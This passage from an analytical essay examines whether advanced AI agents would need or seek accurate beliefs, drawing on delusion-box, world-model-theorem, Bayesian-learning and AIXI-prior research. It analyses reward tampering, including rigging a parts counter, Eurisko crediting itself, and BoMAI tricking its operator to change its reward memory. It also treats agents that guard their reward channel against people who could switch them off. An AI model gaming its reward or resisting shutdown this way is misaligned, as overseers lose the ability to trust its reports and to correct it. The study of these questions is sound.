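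Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal implies that such agents are possible, but it doesn't establish how common they would be. He qualifies the claim by noting that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. A superintelligent agent could want to be ignorant about the end of a novel or the contents of a file, but if it wanted to be ignorant about most things, it would soon lose the skill at prediction that made it superintelligent.

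### The delusion box

Suppose the company rewards the factory agent according to a counter at the end of the production line, which normally shows how many parts the factory has made. If the agent's final goal is to make the reading high, its goal is signal-directed, meaning that it is defined by what the agent observes or receives rather than by the state of the world. The agent could achieve that goal by rewiring the counter, without making any parts.

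Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an action and may also write a program for the box. The box runs the program on the true observation and passes the result to the agent. At first, it passes observations through unchanged.

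Their agents resemble AIXI, a theoretical ideal that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed. No real computer could run such an agent. Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs about what four of these agents would do:

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it receives | It sets its reward to the maximum |
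| Goal-seeker | The chance of observing success soon | It shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Predictor | The number of observations it predicts correctly | It shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | What it learns about its environment | It does not use the box consistently |

The reinforcement learner can receive rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Let *P* be its credence that it has a delusion box, and let *m* be the average reward it expects if a box exists but it doesn't use it. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least *P*, since the box would give it a reward of 1. If it doesn't, it expects at most *Pm* + (1 - *P*), because even without a box it can't get more than 1. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

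*P* > 1 / (2 - *m*)

If it would otherwise get an average reward of 0.5, a credence just above two-thirds is enough.

The goal-seeker needs much less confidence that the box exists, because the value of success halves with every step it has to wait. Suppose real success would take 20 steps, while the box could produce the right observations in 3. The agent will use the box if its credence is above 2³ / 2²⁰, or about 1 in 131,000. If success means "a full warehouse appears on camera", an agent above that threshold will use the box to show itself a full warehouse.

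The predictor avoids the surprises of a complicated world by giving itself something simple to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. The knowledge-seeker wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It writes the box's output itself, so it learns little from that output beyond the fact that the box exists. To learn about the world outside, it has to leave its observations unaltered.

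Ring and Orseau suggest that the knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence, because only this agent behaves as its designers intended. But it avoids the box because its final goal is knowledge, so its behavior doesn't support the idea that agents with other final goals would want accurate observations as a means to those goals.

According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had previously reached a similar conclusion about reward. He argued that AIXI would take control of its reward channel instead of doing what its users meant to reward.

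### Goals about the world

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro predicts that an advanced AI system would try to protect its measure of success against "counterfeit utility," his term for a high score that an agent gets by interfering with that measure. One of his examples is Eurisko, an early AI program that rated its own rules by how much they contributed to good results. One rule gained a very high rating by finding other successful rules and adding itself to the list of those that had proposed them.

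This prediction depends on what the agent wants. It makes sense for an agent that wants parts and uses the counter only to keep track of them, because that agent would see that rigging the counter leaves the warehouse empty. But if the agent's final goal is a high reading, a rigged counter gives it exactly what it wants. Ring and Orseau write that, from the agent's perspective, "it is just doing its job".

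Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers deliberately build agents that don't benefit from ignorance or false signals, by giving them a model-based utility function. This function assigns utility to the state of the world according to the agent's model. The agent first uses its observations to learn how the world works and what state it is in. It then predicts how each plan would change the world, and evaluates the predicted world instead of the predicted observations.

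Suppose the agent can spend a day making 500 parts, or can stop the line and rig the counter to show a million. Its model predicts both the number of parts and the reading:

| Plan | Parts | Reading | Better for a goal about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the line | 500 | 500 | Parts |
| Rig the counter | 0 | 1,000,000 | The reading |

The agent with a model-based utility function runs the line. It also has a reason to protect the counter, because a false reading could later lead it to plan badly. For this agent, accurate observations are a means to its goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect.

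One objection is that the agent's model might be wrong. If training had left it falsely believing that changing the number on the counter creates parts, it would rig the counter to make them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, an abstract that also defends the proposal, accepts that it requires an accurate model. The reply is that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

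That reply is fair for gross errors, which would soon show up in the agent's behaviour, but it is less reassuring about subtle ones. An agent could run a factory very well for years while misunderstanding what its goal refers to, if the misunderstanding had no effect until the agent found a way to tamper with the counter.

Hibbard also recognises a related problem for agents that learn what to value from people. If such an agent assigns utility by how much people like the results, it could change people to like whatever it does, and its model of their altered opinions would still be accurate. He proposes that the agent judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time, so that altering people later would not improve its score.

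Whether an agent would use a delusion box therefore depends on its goal, and rewarding the agent does not determine which goal it has. An agent that wants parts and an agent that wants high readings will behave the same way as long as the counter works and the agent can't tamper with it, so a developer who saw only that behaviour could not tell them apart.

### Ignorance, corrupted signals and false beliefs

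Most of these cases show that some agents do better with ignorance or false signals, which is a weaker claim than that they would do better with false beliefs. An agent may avoid learning a fact without believing anything false, and it may corrupt its own observations while knowing that they are corrupt.

The farmers who silence the forecaster avoid learning a fact, but each still has a credence of one half that their own crop will fail, which is correct given what they know. Similarly, the examiner who covers the names on the essays doesn't form a false belief about who wrote them.

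The reinforcement learner with a delusion box corrupts part of what it observes, but it need not be mistaken about anything. It uses the box because it correctly believes that the box will produce a high reward. It can leave its other observations unchanged, and Ring and Orseau note that it can still reason and receive information from the world. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace all of their observations, so they blind themselves. Their memories of the world may be accurate at first, but will become out of date.

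An agent with a delusion box may also need accurate beliefs to keep the box working. In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and change the agent's program. In one simple case, the environment can replace the reinforcement learner with a "simpleton" that always gets a reward of 0. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it survives, so the best strategy for getting reward is also the best strategy for survival.

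Such an agent has good reasons to understand its power supply, the people who could switch it off and anything else that threatens the box, so its world model would be accurate about threats but might be poor about everything else. If the doubtful alloy supports the roof over its computers, it has reason to test the alloy. If the alloy supports only the furnace, the agent may not care whether the furnace collapses, unless the collapse would lead the company to replace the agent.

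A survival-seeking agent might stop learning too early, even about threats. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes such an agent's program for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. After enough bad experiences, the agent will never try the action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

The predictor faces a harder choice, because it needs information about the world to protect itself but makes more prediction errors whenever it looks. Ring and Orseau suspect that it would find the box attractive anyway. The goal-seeker has a similar conflict, and may first try to make itself safe, for instance by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before it uses the box.

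A variation on the game of Chicken comes closest to showing a useful false belief. Suppose each driver can read the other's mind, and one is sincerely but wrongly certain that opponents always swerve. Her opponent sees that she won't swerve, so he does. Her false belief works as well as throwing out her steering wheel. But it will also make her crash if she meets someone who has already committed to driving straight, and deliberately making that commitment herself would be just as effective at getting her opponent to swerve, without requiring a false belief.

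The driver also can't keep the belief just because it is useful, since she stops holding it once she recognises that it is false. She could protect it only by avoiding evidence about it, perhaps because she suspects that she is better off not knowing how other drivers behave. An agent that benefits from a planted falsehood may keep it the same way, but it has to stop investigating before it knows what it would find.

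### Agents without rivals

The strategic reasons for ignorance depend on other agents who can react. Bostrom calls a superintelligent agent a "singleton" if it has no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can therefore decide global policy alone. A singleton would have nobody to insure or blackmail it. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, examines whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several that compete and cooperate. If there are several, strategic ignorance could remain important however intelligent they become.

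A singleton might still have some strategic reasons to prefer ignorance. Commitments it made when it had rivals might still bind it. It might also be unable to rule out other powerful superintelligences, perhaps far away, and Bostrom warns that it would then face strategic considerations that nobody fully understands yet. It might even suspect that another superintelligence is running it in a simulation and watching what it learns.

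Having no rivals would not change an agent's attitude to risk or remove a final goal of staying ignorant, but it might give a cautious agent more time and resources for testing. The agent in the furnace example refuses a test that is right 65 percent of the time but would accept one that is right 70 percent of the time. An agent that can run more accurate tests will less often have a reason to refuse them.

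The absence of rivals could make ignorance more likely for an agent with a signal-directed goal. The goal-seeker and the predictor need to watch the world mainly because something might interfere with them. If they had removed every intelligent opponent and built reliable defences against fires, floods and failing hardware, they could stop watching with much less risk. They would have needed a very accurate picture of the world to do this, but would have little use for it afterwards.

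## How accurate a world model competence requires

An agent needs some accurate beliefs to do anything difficult, whether its goal is to make metal parts or keep a rigged counter running. A superintelligent agent can't have many false beliefs if competence requires accuracy about nearly everything, but if it requires accuracy about only a few things, planted falsehoods could survive in the rest of its world model.

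In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem supposedly showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that under this theorem a controller that took the same action in every situation could count as a model. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed instead that an intelligent machine could react to what it senses without representing the world internally, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that does well at a wide range of goals requiring many steps must have an internal model of the world.

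### How choices reveal what an agent expects

The proof concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state the world is in. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of every *P*.

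A simple goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence of *n* subgoals, and an either-or goal lets the agent choose between sequences. For example, a robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues define the agent's failure rate *d* relative to the best possible agent. If *d* is 0.1, then for every goal with up to *n* subgoals, the agent is at least 90 percent as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. They assume nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained, and it need not have consistent credences or maximise expected utility.

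Suppose the beams in the factory sag on 30 percent of the nights when the furnace runs hot, and workers jack them back into place each morning. Somebody gives the agent an either-or goal: the beams must sag on at most *k* of the next ten hot nights, or on more than *k*. The agent's first action, such as pressing a green or a red button, commits it to one alternative. It can't influence the beams, so it should pick the more likely alternative.

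| *k* | Chance of at most *k* sags | Chance of more than *k* sags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best possible agent bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 2 or less, and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 3 or more. An observer who sees the choice flip at 3 can infer from the bets alone that *P* is between about 0.26 and 0.36. If the goal covers 100 nights, the choice flips at 30, and the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306.

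The observer learns less from a worse agent. With a failure rate of 0.1, the agent must still switch at 3, because the wrong alternative at 2 or 3 is much less than 90 percent as likely as the right one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4. The observer can recover a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible result. The agent doesn't have to be good at every conceivable goal, because the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals like these.

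### The bound and what it permits

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 - *P*) / ((*n* - 1)(1 - *d*)) )

In the factory, each night takes two subgoals, one for running the furnace hot and one for the result, and the opening bet takes another. A goal with 101 subgoals therefore covers 50 nights. With a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible errors are as follows:

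| True probability *P* | *n* = 11 | *n* = 101 | *n* = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0015 |

The allowed errors are smaller for rare events, but they can exceed the probabilities themselves. If the beams sag on one hot night in a hundred, an agent that handles goals of 101 subgoals could treat sagging as impossible and still satisfy the bound. The bound falls below *P* only when *n* is above roughly 2 / (*P*(1 - *d*)), which is about 220 subgoals for an event with a probability of 0.01 and 2,200 for a probability of 0.001. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may never have to learn about some rare events.

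The bound is a limit on how large an error could be, and a real agent's error might be smaller, especially if a rare event matters to it. The failure rate measures only whether the agent achieves its goal, so a missed deadline and a collapsed furnace count equally. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that ignored a 1 percent chance of collapse would still choose correctly. If a collapse were worth -10,000, running hot would be worth -1 on average, and the agent would need to know about the risk.

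The formula also implies that even an agent that usually fails must have an almost perfectly accurate world model if its failure rate stays fixed below 1 and its goals are long enough. For example, if an agent is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, but maintains this for goals with 10,001 subgoals, its error for an event with a probability of 0.5 can be at most 0.022.

Agents of one common kind, which choose without randomness using only the current state and the goal, can meet that condition only if they are optimal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any other agent of this kind will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. Small shortfalls could add up over a long task. An agent that is 99 percent as likely as the best to complete each stage is about half as likely to complete 69 stages, and a tenth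 as likely to complete 230. The theorem therefore guarantees only as much accuracy as the agent's actual range of competence supports.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Brooks's position is more plausible for agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose the factory agent only has to keep the beams straight tonight. It needs to know that low heat is safer than high heat, but not whether the chance of sagging at high heat is 0.1 or 0.9. It could learn the right response for each situation without estimating any probabilities.

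Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind, which they call myopic, place no limits on the probabilities. They consider a world in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer learns nothing about them from the agent's choices.

A myopic agent could have an excellent world model but would not need one to succeed. Much of the accuracy the theorem establishes comes from comparing long courses of action, where the agent must know how much more likely one result is than another. A superintelligent agent running a factory for decades would have to make many such comparisons, but one that only answers isolated questions might not.

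### Recovering models in small random worlds

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. Their agents learned by wandering at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, and the researchers trained ten agents for each length of training. They then recovered each agent's world model from its choices alone and compared it with the true probabilities. The average errors included these:

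| Greatest length of the test goals | After 500 steps of training | After 10,000 steps of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Longer goals halved the error for the agents with the most training but hardly reduced it for those with the least. A plausible reason is that the least-trained agents' estimates were inaccurate, so reading them more exactly would not bring the results closer to the truth.

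Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered accurate models from agents that did well on average. This is encouraging for applying the theorem to real systems, which also fail at some tasks.

However, the researchers built these agents to estimate probabilities and plan with them. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a world model from an agent that has one. It does not test whether an agent built without an explicit model would develop one as it became competent, a claim that rests on the proof. The experiment also used a world of only 20 states, which is far simpler than a factory.

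### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything. The factory agent has cameras and gauges but can't see inside the metal. Two papers from 2026 extend the theorem to such agents.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent with a failure rate below one half can't avoid learning about its world by acting at random. Above that limit, it could toss a coin for every either-or goal and reveal nothing about its world. Randomness still weakens the guarantee. For an event with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals that cover 50 nights, it raises the largest possible error from about 0.07 to about 0.12.

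Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. Suppose the agent must get either a sag on the next hot night or several nights in a row without one. If the chance of a sag is 0.3, the probability of three nights without a sag is 0.34, and the probability of four is 0.24. The best agent therefore prefers three nights without a sag to a sag, but prefers a sag to four nights without one. An observer who saw both choices could infer that the chance of a sag is between 0.28 and 0.32.

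The theorem holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof concern the true states and have no deadline. The agent can place its opening bet and then act at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs to know the relevant probability for the bet, but it may achieve the goal without finding out that it has. The proof doesn't explain how an agent that can't tell states apart could have learned the probability.

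Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It can also fail if the agent's goals concern what it observes rather than the true states. In a world where every state looks the same, an agent with such goals could be optimal while knowing nothing about the probabilities. An agent whose goal concerns the reading on a factory's parts counter may not need to know how many parts the factory makes once it has rigged the counter.

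In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) instead states the agent's goals as bets about future observations and requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of tests. If an event has a probability of 0.9, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on that bet takes the wrong side 11 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.55, an agent with the same failure rate can take the wrong side 55 percent of the time, because the wrong choice loses so little.

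A simple bet shows only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. An agent that bets the alloy will hold may put the chance at 51 percent or 99 percent. An observer can narrow this down by offering a choice between that bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying the lottery's chance. Nayebi proves that ten such lotteries are enough to recover a perfect bettor's probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05. If the bettor has an average failure rate of 0.01, the limit on the typical error rises to 0.15.

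Good performance can also require memory. Suppose two beams look the same on camera, but one has been hot for a week and the other for six months. The first will probably stay straight for another month, and the second will probably sag. An agent that treats them alike will make a bad bet about at least one, so an agent must keep track of how long each beam has been hot to bet well on both.

The agent doesn't need to remember the age of a beam if none of its tasks depends on it. Nayebi emphasises that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Grimm and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by identifying false models that lead to the right choices. Two superintelligent agents with different tasks might therefore have world models that are accurate about different things. Nayebi also proves that, under certain conditions, two agents that do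 well on the same tests and make no unnecessary distinctions must divide up the possible situations in the same way.

### Accurate about one part of the world

An imperfect agent won't be good at everything, so Lu and colleagues try to certify one probability at a time. They construct goals for which the best possible success rate depends only on that probability, such as getting exactly three sags or exactly four. They certify the agent's estimate if its choices are close enough to those the true probability would justify.

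They prove that the error in a certified estimate is at most

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 - 2*d*)) + *d* *P*(1 - *P*) / (1 - 2*d*)

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 100 and a failure rate of 0.01, this is about 0.008, compared with 0.07 for the bound of Richens and colleagues. If the failure rate stays the same, the advantage disappears for very long goals because only the first term shrinks as *n* grows.

To certify an estimate, an auditor must already know the true probability or have a good independent estimate of it. The method could help a company check its factory agent, but the agent couldn't use it to find a mistake that nobody else had noticed. Lu and colleagues also make no claim about estimates that fail the check, since the agent might have a false model or have planned badly with a true one.

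An agent in a maze of 625 cells illustrates uneven competence. It planned its routes with a model it had built from limited random exploration. When researchers put a key and a door in places where they had certified the model, the agent found nearly the best route to both. When they put a pen and paper in places where the model had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

The maze supports the view that an agent can be very good at one long task while being wrong about other parts of its world. But this agent had to plan with what it had learned at random. A superintelligent agent that expected to need the pen could explore that part of the maze first. Whether it would do so depends on its goals and on whether it realises its model is poor there.

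### Why accuracy need not mean seeking accuracy

The theorem of Richens and colleagues describes what must be true of an agent that is already competent, however it got that way. Similarly, a person who translates Finnish well must know a lot of Finnish, but we can't conclude that somebody who knows no Finnish will study it, or that the translator enjoys grammar. A developer could have trained the agent on millions of examples, and the agent itself might never have looked for information.

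A factory agent is certain that the beams never sag, but they actually sag on 30 percent of hot nights. If it must bet on either no sags in ten hot nights or at least one, it bets on none. That bet wins 3 percent of the time and the other wins 97 percent, so the agent has a failure rate of about 0.97 on this goal and is not competent in the theorem's sense. The theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will investigate its losses or keep losing. That depends partly on whether the false belief can keep the agent from correcting it.

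The same agent may plan well given what it believes. Richens and colleagues note that if we assume only that an agent is competent according to its own world model, their method recovers that model instead of the true one, so here it would recover the false belief about the beams. Lu and colleagues prove a related result: when an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always some false model under which its choices would have been good. Consistent behaviour is therefore evidence of what an agent expects, but only success in the real world is evidence that its expectations are right.

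The theorem concerns an agent's choices, not its statements. A language model might repeat the handbooks' claim that the alloy is safe, yet choose steel whenever it needs a material to hold up a furnace. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models' answers and decisions usually fit a single belief, which suggests that such mismatches are uncommon in strong models, but the theorem doesn't rule them out. Richens and colleagues say they can't draw deeper conclusions about what an agent knows, or show that it uses the recovered model to plan.

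An agent can also be fully competent at long goals and still hold some false beliefs. Suppose a door sticks at the same moment the beams sag each night. An agent could predict both events perfectly while believing that the door bends the beams. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve new goals in the same world without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but needs to know this to adapt to changes in the world. If the company fitted a stronger door, the agent might wrongly expect the beams to stay straight.

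A more basic difficulty in applying the theorem to a superintelligent agent is that the theorem concerns agents that could do well at many different goals, while the factory agent and Bostrom's sand counter each have only one final goal. A defender of broad accuracy can reply that an agent with an open-ended final goal will also have to pursue many different instrumental goals. If it can do well at any goal that might come up, it must already have the accuracy that goal would require, even if the goal never comes up.

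This reply is persuasive for an agent that can take on almost any task, which is what most people mean by superintelligence. But the theorem compares the agent with the best possible agent, while the usual definition of superintelligence compares it with humans. An agent could run factories far better than any human and still fall well short of the best possible agent. It could also learn what it needs for each new task when the task arrives, without being accurate about everything beforehand. Richens and colleagues expect some learning during deployment to be necessary where nobody can model the world well enough in advance.

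### What would settle the dispute

An experiment could distinguish the accuracy competence requires from the accuracy an agent seeks. Researchers could train agents with no built-in world model and give half of them a false belief about the result of one action. They could then train the agents on steadily longer and more varied goals, but give some groups no goals that depended on the false belief. After each stage, they could infer the agents' world models from their choices.

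If competence requires only part of the truth, the false belief should survive in the groups whose goals never test it, and those agents should do as well at everything else as agents without it. If accuracy about one thing requires accuracy about most others, the belief should disappear even in those groups, or their performance on other goals should suffer. The result would probably depend on how closely the false belief was connected to other beliefs, so the researchers would need to try several false ones.

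To find out whether agents seek accuracy, the researchers could let some of them run a test before choosing, and vary how long the test takes. If an agent corrected the falsehood only after training punished its mistakes, that would support the theorem but would not show any motive to investigate. Giving up time to check the belief before making any mistakes would be evidence of such a motive.

Even a clear result would leave open how much of an agent's world model its work tests in real deployments. For the factory agent, someone could review a year of its decisions and count how many would have changed if a particular belief had been different.

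## Whether a false belief can prevent its own correction

An agent can have good reason to correct a false belief and still fail, because it judges new evidence by the beliefs it already has. In favourable conditions, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule corrects a confident false belief fairly quickly. But a false belief can lead the agent to dismiss good evidence as worthless, or to avoid looking where it might find some.

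### How evidence overcomes a confident mistake

Suppose the factory agent gives the false statement "this alloy is safe at high heat" odds of 999 to 1 in favour. It then makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the alloy is unsafe as if it is safe. Together they divide the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaving them at 999 to 1,024, or about even. Ten more such observations reduce the agent's credence in the falsehood to less than 0.001.

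Greater confidence in a false belief delays its correction only modestly. If each observation halves the odds in favor of the belief, an agent that starts at a million to one needs about 20 observations to reach even odds, and one that starts at a billion to one needs about 30. In practice, some evidence will be misleading, which slows the correction. If a test is right two times out of three, each result halves or doubles the odds, and each wrong result cancels a right one. The agent then gains about one halving for every three tests, so from a thousand to one it typically needs about 30 tests instead of ten.

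Agents whose estimates start far apart can also end up close together. Suppose two agents watch beams that sag on 30 percent of hot nights. One starts as if it had seen one sag in 20 nights, and the other as if it had seen ten, so they first put the chance of a sag at 5 and 50 percent. After 100 nights with 30 sags, their estimates are 26 and 33 percent. After 1,000 nights with 300 sags, both are within half a percentage point of 30 percent.

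David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents it, two agents may start with different credences, but they must give zero probability to the same events. If they keep seeing the same evidence, they will eventually give similar probabilities to every future event. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) points out that the result also means a Bayesian agent's predictions will eventually be accurate, as long as the agent doesn't give zero probability to anything that has a real chance of happening.

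An agent that gives the true model of the world a prior above zero can't go on making clearly worse predictions than that model forever. Suppose the prior is 1 in 1,000. The agent's predictions average over all its models, so the probability it gives to any series of observations is at least a thousandth of what the true model gives. Each time the true model gives twice as much probability to what happens as the agent does, the ratio between their probabilities for the whole series doubles. The ratio can't exceed 1,000, so on balance it can double only about ten times. If the true model has a prior of zero, there is no such limit.

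### When the agent has ruled out the truth

No evidence can raise a credence of exactly zero, just as a test has no value to an agent that is already certain. An agent may give the truth zero credence because none of its models include it, without ever having considered and rejected it.

Suppose the agent considers only two possibilities, that the beams sag on 10 percent of hot nights or on 50 percent, and initially thinks them equally likely. The true figure is 30 percent. After 100 hot nights with 30 sags, the odds are more than 1,200 to 1 in favour of 50 percent. The agent grows more confident that the beams sag on 50 percent of hot nights, although it sees them sag on about 30 percent.

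Economists call a model like this misspecified. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that agents with misspecified models can settle into beliefs that are wrong even about what they regularly observe. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), such agents revise their credences only within their model, and only the outside analyst considers that the model may be wrong.

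A capable agent could do the analyst's job itself. If the beams sagged on half of all hot nights, the chance of seeing 30 sags or fewer in 100 nights would be about 1 in 25,000. An agent that remained somewhat suspicious of all its models would notice how unlikely its observations were and look for a better model. This is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from a capable mind in the flat-Earth argument, but doing so takes more than applying Bayes' rule to a fixed set of possibilities.

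### When the agent misjudges its sources

How much weight an agent gives an observation depends on what it believes about the source. Suppose a laboratory's report that the alloy sags should count 2 to 1 in favour of the truth. If the agent thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the laboratory measures anything, and that otherwise it reports the result of a coin toss, the agent will count the report as only about 1.07 to 1. The table starts from odds of 999 to 1 for the falsehood and assumes that each report comes from a different laboratory.

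| How much each report favours the truth, in the agent's view | Odds of the falsehood after ten reports | Reports needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 | 10 |
| 1.07 to 1 | 508 to 1 | About 100 |
| 1.01 to 1 | 904 to 1 | About 700 |
| 1 to 1 | 999 to 1 | No number is enough |
| 1 to 2 | About a million to 1 | Each report makes things worse |

The last row describes an agent that thinks these laboratories usually report the opposite of the truth.

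Many reports from one distrusted source can have even less effect. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 that a certain laboratory reports sagging whatever it measures. Then the agent must give a long run of such reports a probability of at least 0.9 if the alloy is safe, and it can't give them more than 1 if the alloy is unsafe. So a thousand reports together can't favour the truth by more than 1 to 0.9, or about 1.11 to 1.

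The agent might still learn that it was wrong about the laboratory. If the laboratory reported that other alloys were safe, the agent would have to give up its belief that the laboratory always reports sagging, and the limit would disappear. The agent could also buy its own oven and test the alloy itself. A false belief about a source therefore does the most harm when the agent has no other way to check either the source or what it reports on.

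*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) studies people who relay messages that sometimes change on the way. If people are slightly uncertain about how often messages change, those close to the original sources can still learn the truth, but those far away hardly change their minds. This happens even though everyone starts with the same beliefs and follows Bayes' rule. An agent that knows about metals only from handbooks that copied other handbooks is similarly far from the original measurements.

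Agreement among experts may not help either. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) considers an observer who watches a series of people make choices and wants to know whether their source of information is any good. The observer is sure to find out eventually only if people with a worthless source would never settle on one choice. If engineers might all have settled on the alloy by copying each other, the agent may never learn from their agreement whether any of them had good evidence.

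### When a false model fits everything the agent sees

If an agent builds a factory with a furnace from an alloy it wrongly believes is safe, it will eventually see the beams sag. The opposite mistake is harder to discover. Suppose a second alloy is cheap and excellent, but the agent wrongly believes, based on its handbooks, that the alloy shatters without warning. The agent always buys something else, so it never sees evidence against this belief.

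In what economists call a "self-confirming equilibrium", people's beliefs fit everything they observe, given how they all act, but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* connects this idea to Bayesian learning. Even if an agent's model includes the truth, the agent may act in ways that produce no evidence to distinguish the truth from a false belief.

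Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same difficulty in BoMAI, a hypothetical agent they designed. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator types in its rewards. If BoMAI gives the true model of its environment a prior probability above zero, its predictions about the results of its own behaviour approach the true probabilities. Cohen and colleagues call a model accurate "on-policy" if it predicts well as long as the agent keeps acting as it does.

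Two models of BoMAI's reward could both be accurate in this sense. In one, the reward is the number that the operator types, and in the other it is whatever number is in the computer's memory. The numbers match as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so nothing BoMAI has observed favours either model. The models give different predictions for what would happen if BoMAI tricked the operator into starting a process that changed the memory.

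Since the evidence can't show which model is right, Cohen and colleagues rely on the prior. They give less weight to models that need more memory, and assume that a model in which BoMAI gains by influencing the outside world will need more. With a different prior, BoMAI might settle on that model instead, and more experience of the same kind would not correct the error.

### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

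AIXI, the theoretical ideal that Ring and Orseau's agents resemble, maximises its expected reward. It gives every computable environment a prior above zero, with more weight on simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI has reason to explore because reducing its uncertainty helps it to earn more reward later. But AIXI is optimal only on average, with each environment weighted by its prior. How simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it, so AIXI could have many different priors.

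Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that some of these priors would trap AIXI into following a given policy. For any policy that a computer could carry out and any number *e* above zero, however small, they construct a prior that still gives every computable environment some weight. Under this prior, AIXI's only best action is the one the policy prescribes, as long as AIXI has followed the policy so far and expects an average reward above *e* from continuing. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the possible actions and observations are finite in number, and that AIXI discounts later rewards enough to keep their total finite.

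Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Its construction is simple, and here *e* is 0.01:

1. They begin with an ordinary prior and add one environment, which they call hell. As long as AIXI follows the policy, hell produces the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, as the ordinary prior predicts. After any deviation, the reward is 0 forever.
2. They give hell so much weight that AIXI's credence in it is 1 / 1.01, or about 0.99.
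3. While AIXI follows the policy, each observation is exactly as likely in hell as under the ordinary prior. Every observation therefore counts 1 to 1, and the credence of 0.99 never changes.
4. If AIXI deviates, it has about a 0.0099 chance of not being in hell, and its reward cannot be more than 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.0099.
5. Continuing is worth more than 0.01, so AIXI continues. It faces the same calculation at the next step.

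AIXI will abandon the policy only if it expects almost no reward from continuing to follow it, so it will stick with even a mediocre policy. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third digit right. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI will keep earning an average of one third per digit, even though it could earn one half by guessing at random.

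This happens even though AIXI assigns the true environment a prior probability above zero. Its predictions about the results of the actions it takes become accurate, as the convergence theorems imply, but its false belief is about actions it never takes.

According to Leike and Hutter, other Bayesian agents that learn from rewards are also vulnerable if we can choose their priors freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version of the theorem in which every environment has a near-copy that punishes deviation. One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. It can succeed at predicting digits because threats about later rewards can't deter it. Certain agents that look further and further ahead also avoid the problem if they know that they can always get from any state to any other, since this rules out a hell with no way out.

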